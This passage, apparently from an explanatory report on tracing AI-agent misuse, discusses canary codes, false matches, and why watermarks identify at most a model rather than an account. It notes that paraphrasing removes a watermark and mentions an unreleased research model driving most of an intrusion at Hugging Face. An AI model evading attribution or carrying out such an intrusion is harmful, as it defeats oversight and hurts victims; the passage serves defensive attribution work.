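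A match can also implicate the wrong party. An operator who spots the code SQ-8F3K-2217 could send it to Acme's customer-service agent within the time window, and Acme's account would also match. Even a correct match identifies only an account, which someone may have opened with a stolen card. The provider should compare the rest of the session with the reported behaviour before it suspends an account.

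### Watermarks and accounts

A watermark in the model's text would avoid the need to plant anything, but it would show the supplier at most which model wrote a fraudulent order, because the provider builds the same statistical pattern into the model's answers for all its customers. Acme's agent and the fraudster's may use the same model, in which case their orders would have the same watermark. The fingerprint tests used to audit resellers have the same limitation.

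A provider could in principle give each account its own watermark pattern. To trace a text, it would then have to check the text against every customer's pattern. With a million accounts, even a test with a one-in-a-million false alarm rate would produce about one false match per text. A test that reliable needs a long text, and the false police tip was only about 30 words. The fraudster could also remove the watermark by paraphrasing the text. With a canary, the content comes from the victim's side, and the provider can find the account in its log.

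In the Hugging Face intrusion, unusually, recognising the model would have been enough to identify the operator, because OpenAI's unreleased research model drove most of the intrusion and only a few OpenAI employees used that model. But Hugging Face had no samples of the model to compare with, so only OpenAI could have recognised it.
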